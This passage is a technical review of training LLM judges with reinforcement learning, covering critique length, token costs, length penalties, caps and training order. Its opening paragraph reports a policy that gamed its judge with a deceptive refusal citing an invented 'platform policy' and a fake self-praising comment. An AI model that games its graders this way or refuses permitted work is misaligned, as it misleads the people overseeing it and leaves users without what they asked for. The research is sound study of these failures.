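Liu and colleagues then read the high-scoring answers and found that the policy was fooling gpt-oss-120b too. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, one policy refused, citing a made-up "platform policy". It then wrote a line suggesting that its answer had ended, followed by a comment praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b accepted the made-up rule and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark.

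The longer critiques made the small judges better at reproducing gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, including its mistakes. That still helps if the labels are good. But policies that refuse to write essays are clearly worse for users, and the rising scores don't show that the judges' verdicts improved by human standards.

### What the extra tokens cost

Whether a small gain in accuracy justifies longer critiques depends on how often the judge runs. In reinforcement learning, a pairwise judge may have to rank a group of answers to every prompt. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 critiques, which total 14,000 tokens per prompt at 500 tokens each and 140,000 at 5,000 tokens each. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policy could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, or 16,384 for eight answers, so a judge with 5,000-token critiques would write at least eight times as much as the policy.

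Developers can reduce this by comparing fewer pairs of answers. A knockout tournament among eight answers takes seven comparisons, but it finds only the best answer and doesn't fully rank the others. On math problems with eight answers each, RRM-32B picked a correct one 90.0% of the time with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings, a system from chess that scores each answer by its wins and losses against the others.

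Another approach is to arrange the answers in a ring and compare only neighbors, as in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). With 16 answers, this takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each answer appears once in first place and once in second, which cancels any preference for either position.

| Method | Critiques | Tokens at 500 each | Tokens at 5,000 each |
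|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answers, all pairs | 28 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| Eight answers, scored one at a time | 8 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Eight answers, knockout | 7 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| Sixteen answers, all pairs | 120 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Sixteen answers, ring | 16 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Making fewer comparisons saves as many tokens as shortening critiques. A knockout with 2,000-token critiques uses as many tokens as comparing all 28 pairs with 500-token critiques, so a developer with a fixed token budget can choose between longer critiques and more of them.

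Liu and colleagues found that, with eight answers per prompt, training a policy with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments. The pointwise judges that wrote critiques still needed four machines with eight A100 processors each, as many as the policy's own training used. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,840 processor-hours.

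Their effort experiment also shows diminishing returns per token. For eight answers, going from low to medium effort adds about 1,260 tokens and raises agreement by 6.1 points. Going from medium to high adds about 6,250 tokens and raises it by another 3.4 points, which is roughly nine times as many tokens per point. The extra tokens might still be worthwhile, given how much better the high-effort judge's policies did by gpt-oss-120b's scores.

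A judge can also use extra tokens to write several separate critiques of the same pair and take the majority verdict. Sixteen votes raised RRM-7B's RewardBench score from 82.2% to 84.8%, and RRM-32B's from 91.2% to 91.9%. With 32 votes, the 8-billion-parameter J1 rose from 59.2% to 61.9% on PPE's pairs with checkable answers. If each J1 critique had an independent 59.2% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 32 votes would be right about 85% of the time. The much smaller gain suggests that the judge repeats most of its mistakes from one critique to the next. A longer critique might correct some of these by checking an answer more thoroughly. Testing one critique of 5,000 tokens against ten of 500 on the same judge would show which gives more accurate verdicts.

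Chen and colleagues argue in *RM-R1* that developers can hide much of the delay by having the policy write its next batch of answers while the judge grades the current one. Each step then takes as long as the slower of the two jobs, rather than both combined. This works well when the two jobs take about the same time, but the judge still uses the same amount of computing. With 140,000 tokens of critique for 16,384 tokens of answers, the policy would spend most of its time waiting.

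## Penalties and target lengths that hold critiques down

A reward based only on the verdict does not penalize length, so one way to hold critiques down is to add a length penalty. Few developers of judges have tried this, and when Chen and colleagues included length in JudgeLRM's reward, they rewarded longer reasoning. Most of the evidence on length penalties comes from models that solve mathematics problems, where the penalties have often cut tokens but severely reduced accuracy.

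### A bonus for notes near 128 tokens

In *GRPO Judge Experiments*, the blogger kalomaze describes a judge that learned to tell an original text from a copy that another language model had subtly corrupted. The judge saw both texts in random order, wrote notes and picked A or B. In one example, both texts describe a pack of eighth-grade mathematics worksheets, and the judge notices that one contains cut-off phrases such as "output of a function given".

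The prompt specified exactly 128 tokens of notes. A correct verdict earned a reward that grew with the fourth power of the judge's accuracy over the whole batch. Correct formatting added 0.2, and notes close to 128 tokens added a further bonus. The judge received both bonuses only when its verdict was correct.

kalomaze calls the length bonus "a bit of an afterthought" and ran no comparison without it, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the prompt. The judge did still learn with a target length in place. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 started slightly below chance and improved quickly, while the 3-billion-parameter version improved much more slowly.

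The post's example of a correct output has only 50 words, probably around 70 tokens, so the judge could earn reward while far from the target length. The highest-scoring notes tended to follow a template, and they used "Additionally" to add support when the judge seemed confident. A target length rewards lengthening short notes as well as shortening long ones, so some of this may be padding.

The fourth-power rule could also make the bonuses matter more than the verdict. At 50% accuracy, a correct verdict would be worth about 0.06, less than a third of the formatting bonus. Suppose a group has two correct, well-formatted critiques, one correct but badly formatted critique and one wrong one. Without the length bonus, their rewards are 0.26, 0.26, 0.06 and 0, with a mean of about 0.15. The badly formatted critique falls below the mean, so GRPO would make it less likely even though its verdict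 was right. A length penalty can also push a correct critique below the mean.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a general reasoning model, uses a stricter target. Each prompt includes a target length, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, and the reward is the task reward minus a penalty proportional to the distance from that length. Unlike kalomaze's bonus, this penalty applies whether or not the answer is right.

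### A verifier with a length penalty

FlexiVe, from *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025), is the closest thing to a judge trained with an explicit length penalty. It reads one worked solution to a math problem and gives the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Zhong and colleagues trained it with GRPO on about 1,500 examples, starting from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

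FlexiVe's reward was 1 for the right position and 0 otherwise, minus a length penalty. If the solution was labeled as having no error, the penalty rose with every token beyond a short target. If it was labeled as having an error, the penalty applied to critiques shorter or longer than a set range. Both penalties were capped. Throughout training, a template filled in the thinking section so that FlexiVe wrote only a short critique.

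The researchers tested FlexiVe with thinking off and on, taking a majority vote over several critiques. The table shows its F1 score for finding the first wrong step and the number of tokens it wrote over each test set.

| Mode | GSM8K F1 | GSM8K tokens | MATH F1 | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, 2 votes | 61.5% | 0.4 million | 57.2% | 1.5 million |
| Thinking off, 128 votes | 66.7% | 23.7 million | 65.0% | 96.8 million |
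| Thinking on, 2 votes | 82.3% | 2.4 million | 81.9% | 5.2 million |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 128 short critiques scored 15.6 points lower than two long ones from the same model, despite using about ten times as many tokens. As with J1's votes, the short critiques probably shared the same mistakes. Finding the exact step where a proof goes wrong is harder than choosing between two answers, though, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary judge.

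FlexiVe can also mix the two modes by writing several short critiques and switching to long ones only if the short ones disagree. Starting with 128 short critiques, this method averaged 80.8% over four test sets, compared with 86.3% when it always wrote 64 long critiques.

Zhong and colleagues compared FlexiVe with its starting model and with a model trained by imitation. Neither comparison isolates the length penalty, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

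### Judges that skip the critique when they are confident

Some judges save tokens by writing a critique only when necessary. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a judge called F/S-RM on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to give A or B as its first token. Next they added the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to write a critique, and trained that mode with GRPO. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and a badly formatted output −1.

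In use, F/S-RM always starts with the one-token verdict. It then writes a critique only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the other depends on how much probability is on unrelated words. A measure counts as low if it is below its average among correct one-token verdicts in the training data.

*CAMEL* (2026) describes a similar judge with a single confidence threshold. The table compares both judges when they never write a critique, always write one, or write one only when unsure.

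| Judge | Critique | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM 8B | Never | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| F/S-RM 8B | Always | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| F/S-RM 8B | When unsure | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| CAMEL | Never | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| CAMEL | Always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| CAMEL | When unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |

F/S-RM kept essentially all of the benefit of its critiques, while CAMEL kept about 70% on average. F/S-RM saved 39% of tokens on RewardBench, 22% on RM-Bench and 6% on JudgeBench, saving the least where the pairs were hardest. Across the three benchmarks, F/S-RM gave an immediate verdict on 39% of pairs, and about 4% of those verdicts were wrong.

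Wu and colleagues also counted how often the critique changed the verdict given at the first token. Of 700 JudgeBench verdicts, the critique corrected 180 wrong ones and overturned 127 right ones, a net gain of 7.6 points. A method that kept the good changes and avoided the bad ones would reach 90% accuracy. Some of the changes are probably noise, since F/S-RM's critiques vary from one sample to the next.

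Neither judge learned when to write a critique through reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues avoided training directly on the mixture because they argue that outputs of such unequal length make collapse and reward hacking more likely. No published pairwise judge appears to have learned when to write a critique this way, or to have been trained with a simple per-token penalty.

Strong judges lose less when they skip the critique. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning has less room to improve judges as they get larger, because large judges already judge well without it. *Aletheia* (2026) tested judges of computer code trained with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter judge without thinking performed well for its training cost, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version did no better than picking at random in some tests.

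### What a charge per token does

The plainest penalty subtracts a fixed charge for every token:

reward = correctness − c × length

Suppose four critiques have correctness rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and lengths of 300, 300, 1,500 and 300 tokens, and the length penalty c is 0.0005 per token. The penalized rewards are 0.85, 0.85, 0.25 and −0.15, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.94, 0.94, −0.47 and −1.41. Because the long critique's advantage is negative, training makes it less likely even though its verdict was correct.

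In this group, a correct critique falls below the mean once it passes about 970 tokens. The same penalty becomes harsher during training because this limit drops as the judge improves. If fifteen of sixteen critiques are correct, a correct critique gets a negative advantage beyond about 430 tokens when all the others have 300.

Charging only the correct critiques makes the problem worse. The wrong critique then keeps its reward of 0, and the long correct one gets −0.64. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, explain this with some algebra. If p is the share of correct outputs in the group, a correct output's reward differs from the group mean by

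(1 − p) − c × (its length − p × average length of correct outputs)

It would make sense to compare a critique's length with the average for correct outputs, which is 700 tokens here, but the formula multiplies that average by p and so compares it with 525. A correct critique of exactly average length is therefore still penalized for 175 tokens. The gap grows as the share of correct outputs falls, so it is largest on hard questions.

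Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using GRPO with a linear length penalty. On GSM8K, its answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. GSM8K was the easiest of their four test sets, so the loss is surprising if the main risk of a penalty is that it cuts short the reasoning hard problems need.

A length penalty causes a separate problem when every critique in a group is correct. Suppose a pair has seven correct critiques, six with 300 tokens and one with 310. With a verdict-only reward, every advantage would be zero. With a length penalty, the 310-token critique gets an advantage of −2.45 and the others get 0.41, the same as if the longer one had given the wrong verdict. Lowering c makes almost no difference, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which here comes only from length.

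### The collapse in mathematics models

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, minus up to 0.2 if the correct answer was long compared with other correct answers to the same question. This worked for about 40 steps. Average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed at 81.9% while answers shrank to 55% of their original length.

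When the researchers let the run continue, average accuracy dropped sharply to 68.5%, and length fell to 10% of the original. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. On GSM8K, the resulting model still scored 94.6%, less than a percentage point below the original, using 250 tokens per answer instead of 2,370. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, found the same pattern with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained for 1,200 steps under eleven versions of the reward. Before training, it scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer. With a plain penalty of less than 0.00004 per token on every answer, it scored 86.8% with 3,279 tokens at step 400 and 68.0% with 561 tokens at step 1,200.

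Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the largest advantage, which rewards the model for giving up sooner. All eight runs with a continuously varying length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that limited the signal to correct answers or used a simple threshold. The difference is clear, but the rewards also differed in other ways.

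Dividing by the group's own standard deviation limits the size of the advantages, which can't exceed 3.87 in a group of sixteen. They therefore don't grow toward infinity when lengths become nearly equal, contrary to the paper's explanation. The problem is that they don't shrink either, so the pressure to write less never eases.

The sign in the printed reward formula for their smallest penalties is also puzzling, because the formula subtracts up to 0.1 from wrong answers and subtracts the most from short ones. If the code matches the formula, longer wrong answers received a higher reward and the model still collapsed, which contradicts the explanation for those runs.

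Training can collapse even when the reward has no length penalty for wrong answers, as in Dai and colleagues' work. When Lee and colleagues tested a length bonus for correct answers alone, one run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, and another with a different random start collapsed to 59.6% with 591. The more likely common cause is groups in which every answer is correct, because length alone determines the advantages there.

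### Four repairs

GRPO-λ, Dai and colleagues' fix, applies the length penalty only to the 20% of questions in each batch that the model answers best. The other questions keep the ordinary 0-or-1 reward. Training stayed stable for the full 100 steps, average accuracy reached 83.4%, and answers shrank to 53% of their original length.

Lee and colleagues' fix, ACOER, gives correct answers a bonus for brevity and doesn't adjust the reward for wrong ones. It measures each answer against a budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, so the budget shrinks as correct answers get shorter. The weight on the bonus starts small and grows by 2% at a time. If accuracy falls by 2 points or more, the weight shrinks by 5% at a time until accuracy recovers.

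A bonus works better than a penalty, even at the same rate per token, because it widens the gap between correct and wrong answers. If each correct critique in the earlier example of four gets a bonus of 0.0005 for every token it stays under 2,000, the rewards are 1.85, 1.85, 1.25 and 0, and the long critique's advantage becomes slightly positive.

Li and colleagues, in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward instead of adding to it. Their method, GR3, uses

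reward × 1 / (1 + 0.33 × length / group's average length)

A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. GR3 uses 0.33 because it was the largest value tested early in training that almost always left a correct answer of average length with a non-negative advantage. Longer correct answers may still get a negative advantage. GR3 also discards any group in which every answer earns the maximum reward, since only length would separate those answers.

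The table shows the advantages that each rule gives the four critiques.

| Rule | Short correct (two) | Long correct | Short wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Charge on every critique | 0.94 | −0.47 | −1.41 |
| Charge on correct critiques | 0.97 | −0.64 | −1.31 |
| Bonus for short correct critiques | 0.81 | 0.02 | −1.64 |
| GR3 | 0.83 | −0.05 | −1.61 |

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a length penalty can make GRPO discourage a correct answer. In its example, three answers are correct, at 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three are wrong. The penalty lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. The paper's method avoids this by never comparing correct answers with wrong ones.

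DRPO gives each correct answer a weight that falls with its length, and the weights average 1 across the correct answers. With the strongest setting and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the three correct critiques in the running example would get weights of 1.34, 1.34 and 0.31. The long critique gets less than a quarter of the weight of a short one, but training still makes it more likely. A separate term makes wrong answers less likely, whatever their length.

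The next table compares each method with the same kind of training without length control. It includes DDCA, Peng and colleagues' method, which also compares lengths only among correct answers and reduces the pressure on questions the model often gets wrong. The figures are for MATH-500, except DRPO's, which are averages over four mathematics test sets.

| Method | Model size | Correctness reward only | With length control | Tokens saved |
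|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-λ | 8B | 94.4%, 5,440 tokens | 96.0%, 2,990 tokens | 45% |
| ACOER | 1.7B | 88.8%, 4,091 tokens | 88.4%, 2,134 tokens | 48% |
| GR3 | 7B | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens | 65% |
| DRPO | 7B | about 73%, 3,053 tokens | 71.4%, 1,502 tokens | 51% |
| DDCA | 1.5B | 86.1%, 4,166 tokens | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 22% |

The token savings are far too large to be noise, but most of the accuracy differences could be, since 500 questions give a standard error of more than a point. The savings can also hide losses on the hardest questions. ACOER cut tokens by 79% on the easiest level of MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy, but on the hardest level accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

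GR3 has also been useful outside mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write chat answers with rewards from a scalar reward model. Plain GRPO raised its score on one chat benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the length of its answers, to 2,343 tokens. With GR3 it scored 92.8 and used 1,178 tokens, almost the same number as before training.

### Why judges may be harder to shorten safely

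A mathematics model that stops reasoning usually gets the answer wrong, but a judge that stops reasoning is still right at least half the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.0005 per token, a judge that guesses earns 0.5 on average. A 1,000-token critique that is always right earns the same, so any longer critique earns less than guessing. On AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a guess earns almost nothing, so a perfect solution is worth writing up to nearly 2,000 tokens.

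Real judges do better than guessing, so a critique can add even less accuracy. F/S-RM's critiques raised its accuracy on RM-Bench by 7.9 points, so a 500-token critique would gain more reward than it lost only if the penalty were below about 0.00016 per token. RRM-32B's critiques added 0.8 points on RewardBench over a judge without them, so its limit would be ten times lower.

A length penalty below that limit can still make training favor less accurate critiques, because GRPO compares critiques within a group, not average rewards. Suppose each group contains one short critique, correct 80% of the time, and one long critique, correct 88% of the time, with a tiny penalty on length. The long critique scores higher only when it is correct and the short one is wrong, which happens in about 18% of groups if their mistakes are independent. The short critique gets the positive advantage in the other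 82%, so training would favor short critiques however small the penalty.

Larger groups weaken this effect because they more often contain a wrong verdict. Even so, when a judge is 90% accurate, close to half of its groups of seven contain no wrong verdict, and GR3 would discard them. Discarding them should prevent most of the damage, but it also removes the chance to shorten critiques on easy pairs, where shortening is safest.

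Some of the repairs use the share of correct answers to tell hard questions from easy ones, but guessing distorts that signal. When a mathematics model can't solve a problem, that share is near zero and DDCA's length pressure almost disappears. A judge that can't tell which answer is better still guesses right about half the time, so DDCA would apply half its full pressure to a pair that may need more thought. GRPO-λ should be less affected because it applies the penalty only to the fifth of questions with the highest share of correct answers.

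A judge's training data would need a different filter, however. Dai and colleagues kept questions that the model answered correctly two to six times out of eight, to get problems of moderate difficulty. A judge guessing at random would fall in that range on 93% of pairs, so the filter would keep nearly all the pairs that the judge can't judge.

GR3 also needs a change before it can work with RM-R1's or RRM's reward. Those judges get −1 for a wrong verdict, and multiplying −1 by a factor that shrinks with length penalizes long wrong critiques less than short ones. Giving 0 instead of −1 would solve this.

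The mathematics models had more to cut, since they wrote thousands of tokens per answer before length control, while J1's pairwise critiques settled at around 500. The savings in the table probably come largely from removing repetition that a judge trained from a cold start may never have learned. RM-R1 and RRM judges that started from distilled reasoning models are better candidates for length control.

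A judge that learned to write no critique might also score acceptably on a benchmark. F/S-RM scored 87.5% on RewardBench with one-token verdicts, only 4.4 points lower than with critiques. But Liu and colleagues found that policies can exploit a score-only judge that does well on benchmarks, so anyone who penalizes a judge's length should test the judge by training a policy with it.

A target length is less likely than a length penalty to lead to empty critiques, since a critique of zero tokens misses the target too. kalomaze's bonus and FlexiVe's range for solutions with errors both discourage very short critiques. But the developer has to choose the length in advance, and a target of 128 tokens leaves little room to work out the answer to a hard problem.

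All of these rules count tokens regardless of content. A per-token penalty treats the "But wait" that led Think-RM to notice the missing soy sauce the same as an equally long sentence that repeats an earlier point. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) tries to avoid this by training a separate model to score how concise the reasoning is, and ties that score to whether the answer is correct. For a judge, this would mean relying on a second model to score the first one's critique. A developer could instead penalize only the tokens written after the judge's verdict has settled. The soy sauce check would then go unpenalized, but the developer would have to force a verdict at many points in every training critique to find where it settled.

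## Token caps, example critiques and the order of training

Developers can also influence critique length without adding a length term to the reward, by choosing the example critiques that a judge imitates before reinforcement learning, the maximum number of tokens it may write, and the order of its training pairs.

### Think-RM: learning from the longest critiques

Hong and colleagues set out to make a judge reason over thousands of tokens. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote about 350 tokens when comparing two answers. They had QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, write ten critiques for each of 10,000 pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset with human verdicts. They kept the longest critique with the correct verdict for each pair and dropped the pair if all ten were wrong, which left about 6,000 examples.

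The judge imitated these examples and then trained with GRPO, earning 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The researchers expected the examples to contain redundant steps, because QwQ-32B had no special training as a judge, and they used GRPO to trim those steps. The table shows accuracy and average critique length at each stage.

| Test set | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
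|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 validation | 67.5%, 354 tokens | 74.9%, 1,336 tokens | 81.5%, 1,019 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.3%, 353 tokens | 71.5%, 1,588 tokens | 73.3%, 1,125 tokens |
| RewardBench | 71.0%, 382 tokens | 85.4%, 2,267 tokens | 86.4%, 1,423 tokens |
| RM-Bench | 63.8%, 344 tokens | 75.2%, 3,229 tokens | 75.1%, 1,799 tokens |

GRPO shortened the critiques by 24% to 44%, with the largest cut where they were longest. On RM-Bench it removed 1,430 tokens per critique with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that much of the text was redundant. For a second version of the judge, which graded the strength of its preference on a six-level scale, RM-Bench critiques shrank from 3,093 tokens to 1,690 while accuracy went from 72.0% to 72.4%.

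This reinforcement learning lasted only about twelve batches, one pass over 6,000 pairs in batches of 512. The warm-start RM-R1 critiques also shrank at first but later grew, so Think-RM's might have grown too with more training.

The token cap may explain part of the trimming. Think-RM could write at most 4,096 tokens during GRPO but 16,384 in the tests, so the reward favored critiques that finished early. If one in ten of the RM-Bench critiques had run to the 16,384-token limit and GRPO had eliminated only those, the average length would have fallen by about as much as it did. But those critiques would have had no verdict, so eliminating them should have raised accuracy by several points, which didn't happen. Ordinary critiques probably became shorter as well.

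Hong and colleagues also trained the judge on the shortest correct critique for each pair instead of the longest. The judge trained on the longest critiques was more accurate on every benchmark and wrote more. This is a cleaner test of length than most, since the same model wrote both sets of critiques about the same pairs. It doesn't show whether critiques of medium length would have done just as well.

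A comparison with much shorter critiques suggests that the added length helps most in mathematics. The researchers trained the same starting model to imitate human annotators' brief justifications, and its critiques averaged about 100 tokens. On HelpSteer2 it scored 81.0%, nearly the same as Think-RM, whose critiques were ten times as long. On RM-Bench it scored 67.8%, against Think-RM's 75.1%, and the gap was widest in mathematics (59.3% against 72.3%).

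A majority vote over sixteen of the short critiques used 1,535 tokens on RM-Bench and scored only 68.1%, so one long critique did better than many short ones with a similar number of tokens. The short-critique judge had no reinforcement learning, but that can't explain the gap, because Think-RM already scored 75.2% after imitation alone.

Pi and colleagues trained MR. Judge with and without example critiques. When it went straight to reinforcement learning, it scored 70.2% on VL-RewardBench at 3 billion parameters and 72.7% at 7 billion, compared with 72.2% and 75.5% when it first imitated long examples. Without the examples, it seldom re-evaluated an answer. The researchers suspect that the base model's earlier fine-tuning had made its outputs too uniform. GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in some of the sampled critiques, so the examples partly determine what it can reinforce.

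### Length as a sign of doubt

When Think-RM supplies rewards for training another model, it compares that model's answers two at a time. A verdict of A or B doesn't indicate how close the two answers were, so Hong and colleagues treat a longer critique as a sign of more doubt. The winner scores 1 divided by the number of tokens in the critique, and the loser scores the negative of that. A verdict after 500 tokens counts four times as much as one after 2,000.

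An answer's advantage is the sum of its scores against the other answers, divided by a measure of the spread of all the scores. Suppose the first of three answers beats the second and the third after 500 tokens of critique each, and the second beats the third after 2,000. The table shows the advantages and how they change if the critiques get longer.

| Critique lengths, in tokens | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
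|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring length | 0.94 | 0 | −0.94 |
| 500, 500 and 2,000 | 1.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| Ten times longer: 5,000, 5,000 and 20,000 | 1.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| 2,000 tokens added to each: 2,500, 2,500 and 4,000 | 1.06 | −0.20 | −0.86 |

Multiplying the length of every critique by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the spread cancels the factor. Adding the same number of tokens to every critique, as a fixed re-checking routine would, moves the advantages back toward those in the row that ignores length, so the doubt signal weakens even though the judge's doubts haven't changed.

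The table leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero in the formula. With long critiques the scores are tiny, so this constant can matter. If it were one millionth, the first answer's advantage would be 1.02 with the original critiques and 0.23 with critiques ten times longer.

Longer critiques would do the most harm if the growth fell mainly on easy pairs. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics models, which learn in training to overuse reasoning words on trivial questions. If a judge did the same, the clearest comparisons would lose the most weight.

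Most of the evidence that length increases with doubt comes from tasks other than judging. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 reasoned longer about items on which people's estimates varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.50. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a randomly chosen right answer on MATH-500 was shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one about 84% to 93% of the time, depending on the model.

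But length was also the signal that transferred worst between sets of questions, so 1,000 tokens can reflect doubt on one kind of question and routine work on another. Think-RM's formula partly avoids this because it compares only critiques of answers to the same prompt.

It is also unclear whether dividing by length helped the policy that Think-RM trained. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, this policy won 47.2% of the time, while a policy trained with the judge that imitated human justifications won 40.3%. But the Think-RM policy's answers were 17% longer, and after a correction for answer length the win rates were nearly equal, at 31.6% and 31.9%. The experiment did not include a policy trained with the same judge without the division.

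### Caps that change during training

Unlike a length penalty, a token cap does not push critiques that finish within it to be shorter. The cap is hard to choose, though, because one that is too low can leave whole groups without a finished critique to learn from. Some developers of mathematics models therefore change the cap in steps.

In 2025 Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. They raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520. They started with a low cap mainly to save computing time. The staged run took 3,800 processor-hours. They estimated that a run with a cap of at least 32,000 would take 70,000, though it would also have had several times as many steps.

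The low first cap also removed waste. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *FASTCURL* that the starting model's long outputs often repeated themselves and more than 40% of outputs ran past the 8,000-token cap at first. Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIRI* that length dropped sharply during this stage while accuracy rose. According to the *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* model card, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 33% by the end of the first stage and 43% by the end of the second. The third stage also ended at 43%, so the last increase in the cap seems to have added little.

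*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tightened the cap from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, and compared this with imposing the 2,000-token cap from the start. The figures are averages over four mathematics test sets.

| Model | Before | 2,000 from the start | 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
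| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

Tightening the cap in steps was better for both small models, but it didn't help QwQ-32B's accuracy. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, lost accuracy either way. The distilled model had not been through reinforcement learning, and may have made up for the tighter cap by learning to solve more problems.

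All three models averaged well over 2,000 tokens in the tests, where the limit was 32,768. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can still think at length about hard problems. The length may also reflect the training rule. When all sixteen attempts at a hard problem run past the training cap, they all earn zero, so nothing pushes the model to be brief on such problems.

Wen and colleagues alternate between the two directions, moving the cap smoothly from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and back every 640 steps. After three cycles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 43.6% on AIME 2024 with 10,049 tokens. The version they saved after the last phase with a tight cap scored 40.4% with 7,093. DeepScaleR's two-step schedule with the same training algorithm gave 42.8% with 10,453 tokens. The cycles therefore did little for accuracy at full length, and their main benefit is the version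 that uses fewer tokens.

No developer appears to have trained a judge with a cap that changes during training. MR. Judge's cap stayed at 1,024 tokens, which worked best of the values its developers tried. Raising the cap in steps would make little difference to J1, whose critiques settled at 500 tokens under a cap of 4,096. Lowering the cap during training would suit a judge that starts out writing thousands of tokens, as Think-RM and RRM do.

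The stopping rule would need to change, though. At each stage, Hou and colleagues kept the version with the shortest outputs among those whose validation accuracy had fallen by no more than a tenth. Under that rule, a pairwise judge's accuracy could fall from 80% to 72%, losing more than a quarter of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing.

The method in *Anti-Length Shift* may suit judges better. It cuts off only unusually long outputs, and only in groups where every answer is right. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way improved from 30.0% to 43.1% on AIME 2024 while using about a fifth as many tokens as before. A judge that guesses will rarely get all seven verdicts in a group right, so an all-correct group is a fairly reliable sign that the pair is easy.

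### Easy pairs first

The order of the training questions can also affect length if easier questions need less text. Song and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by the length of the question because they thought that questions with many conditions lead a model to check each one repeatedly. They trained their model on the short questions under an 8,000-token cap, then on a mixture under a 16,000-token cap, then on the long questions, and finally on the mixture again. It matched DeepScaleR's 43.1% on AIME 2024 in about half the steps. The schedule changed both the order and the caps, so it's unclear which change reduced the number of steps.

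In tests of order alone, the gains look weak. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared five ways of ordering problems in deductive reasoning and found no consistent advantage over random order, under either imitation or GRPO. The usual argument for a curriculum, that very hard problems may teach little because most attempts fail (*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, 2026), also applies less well to judges. When a judge guesses on hard pairs, the problem is noise instead, and starting with easy pairs might reduce it.

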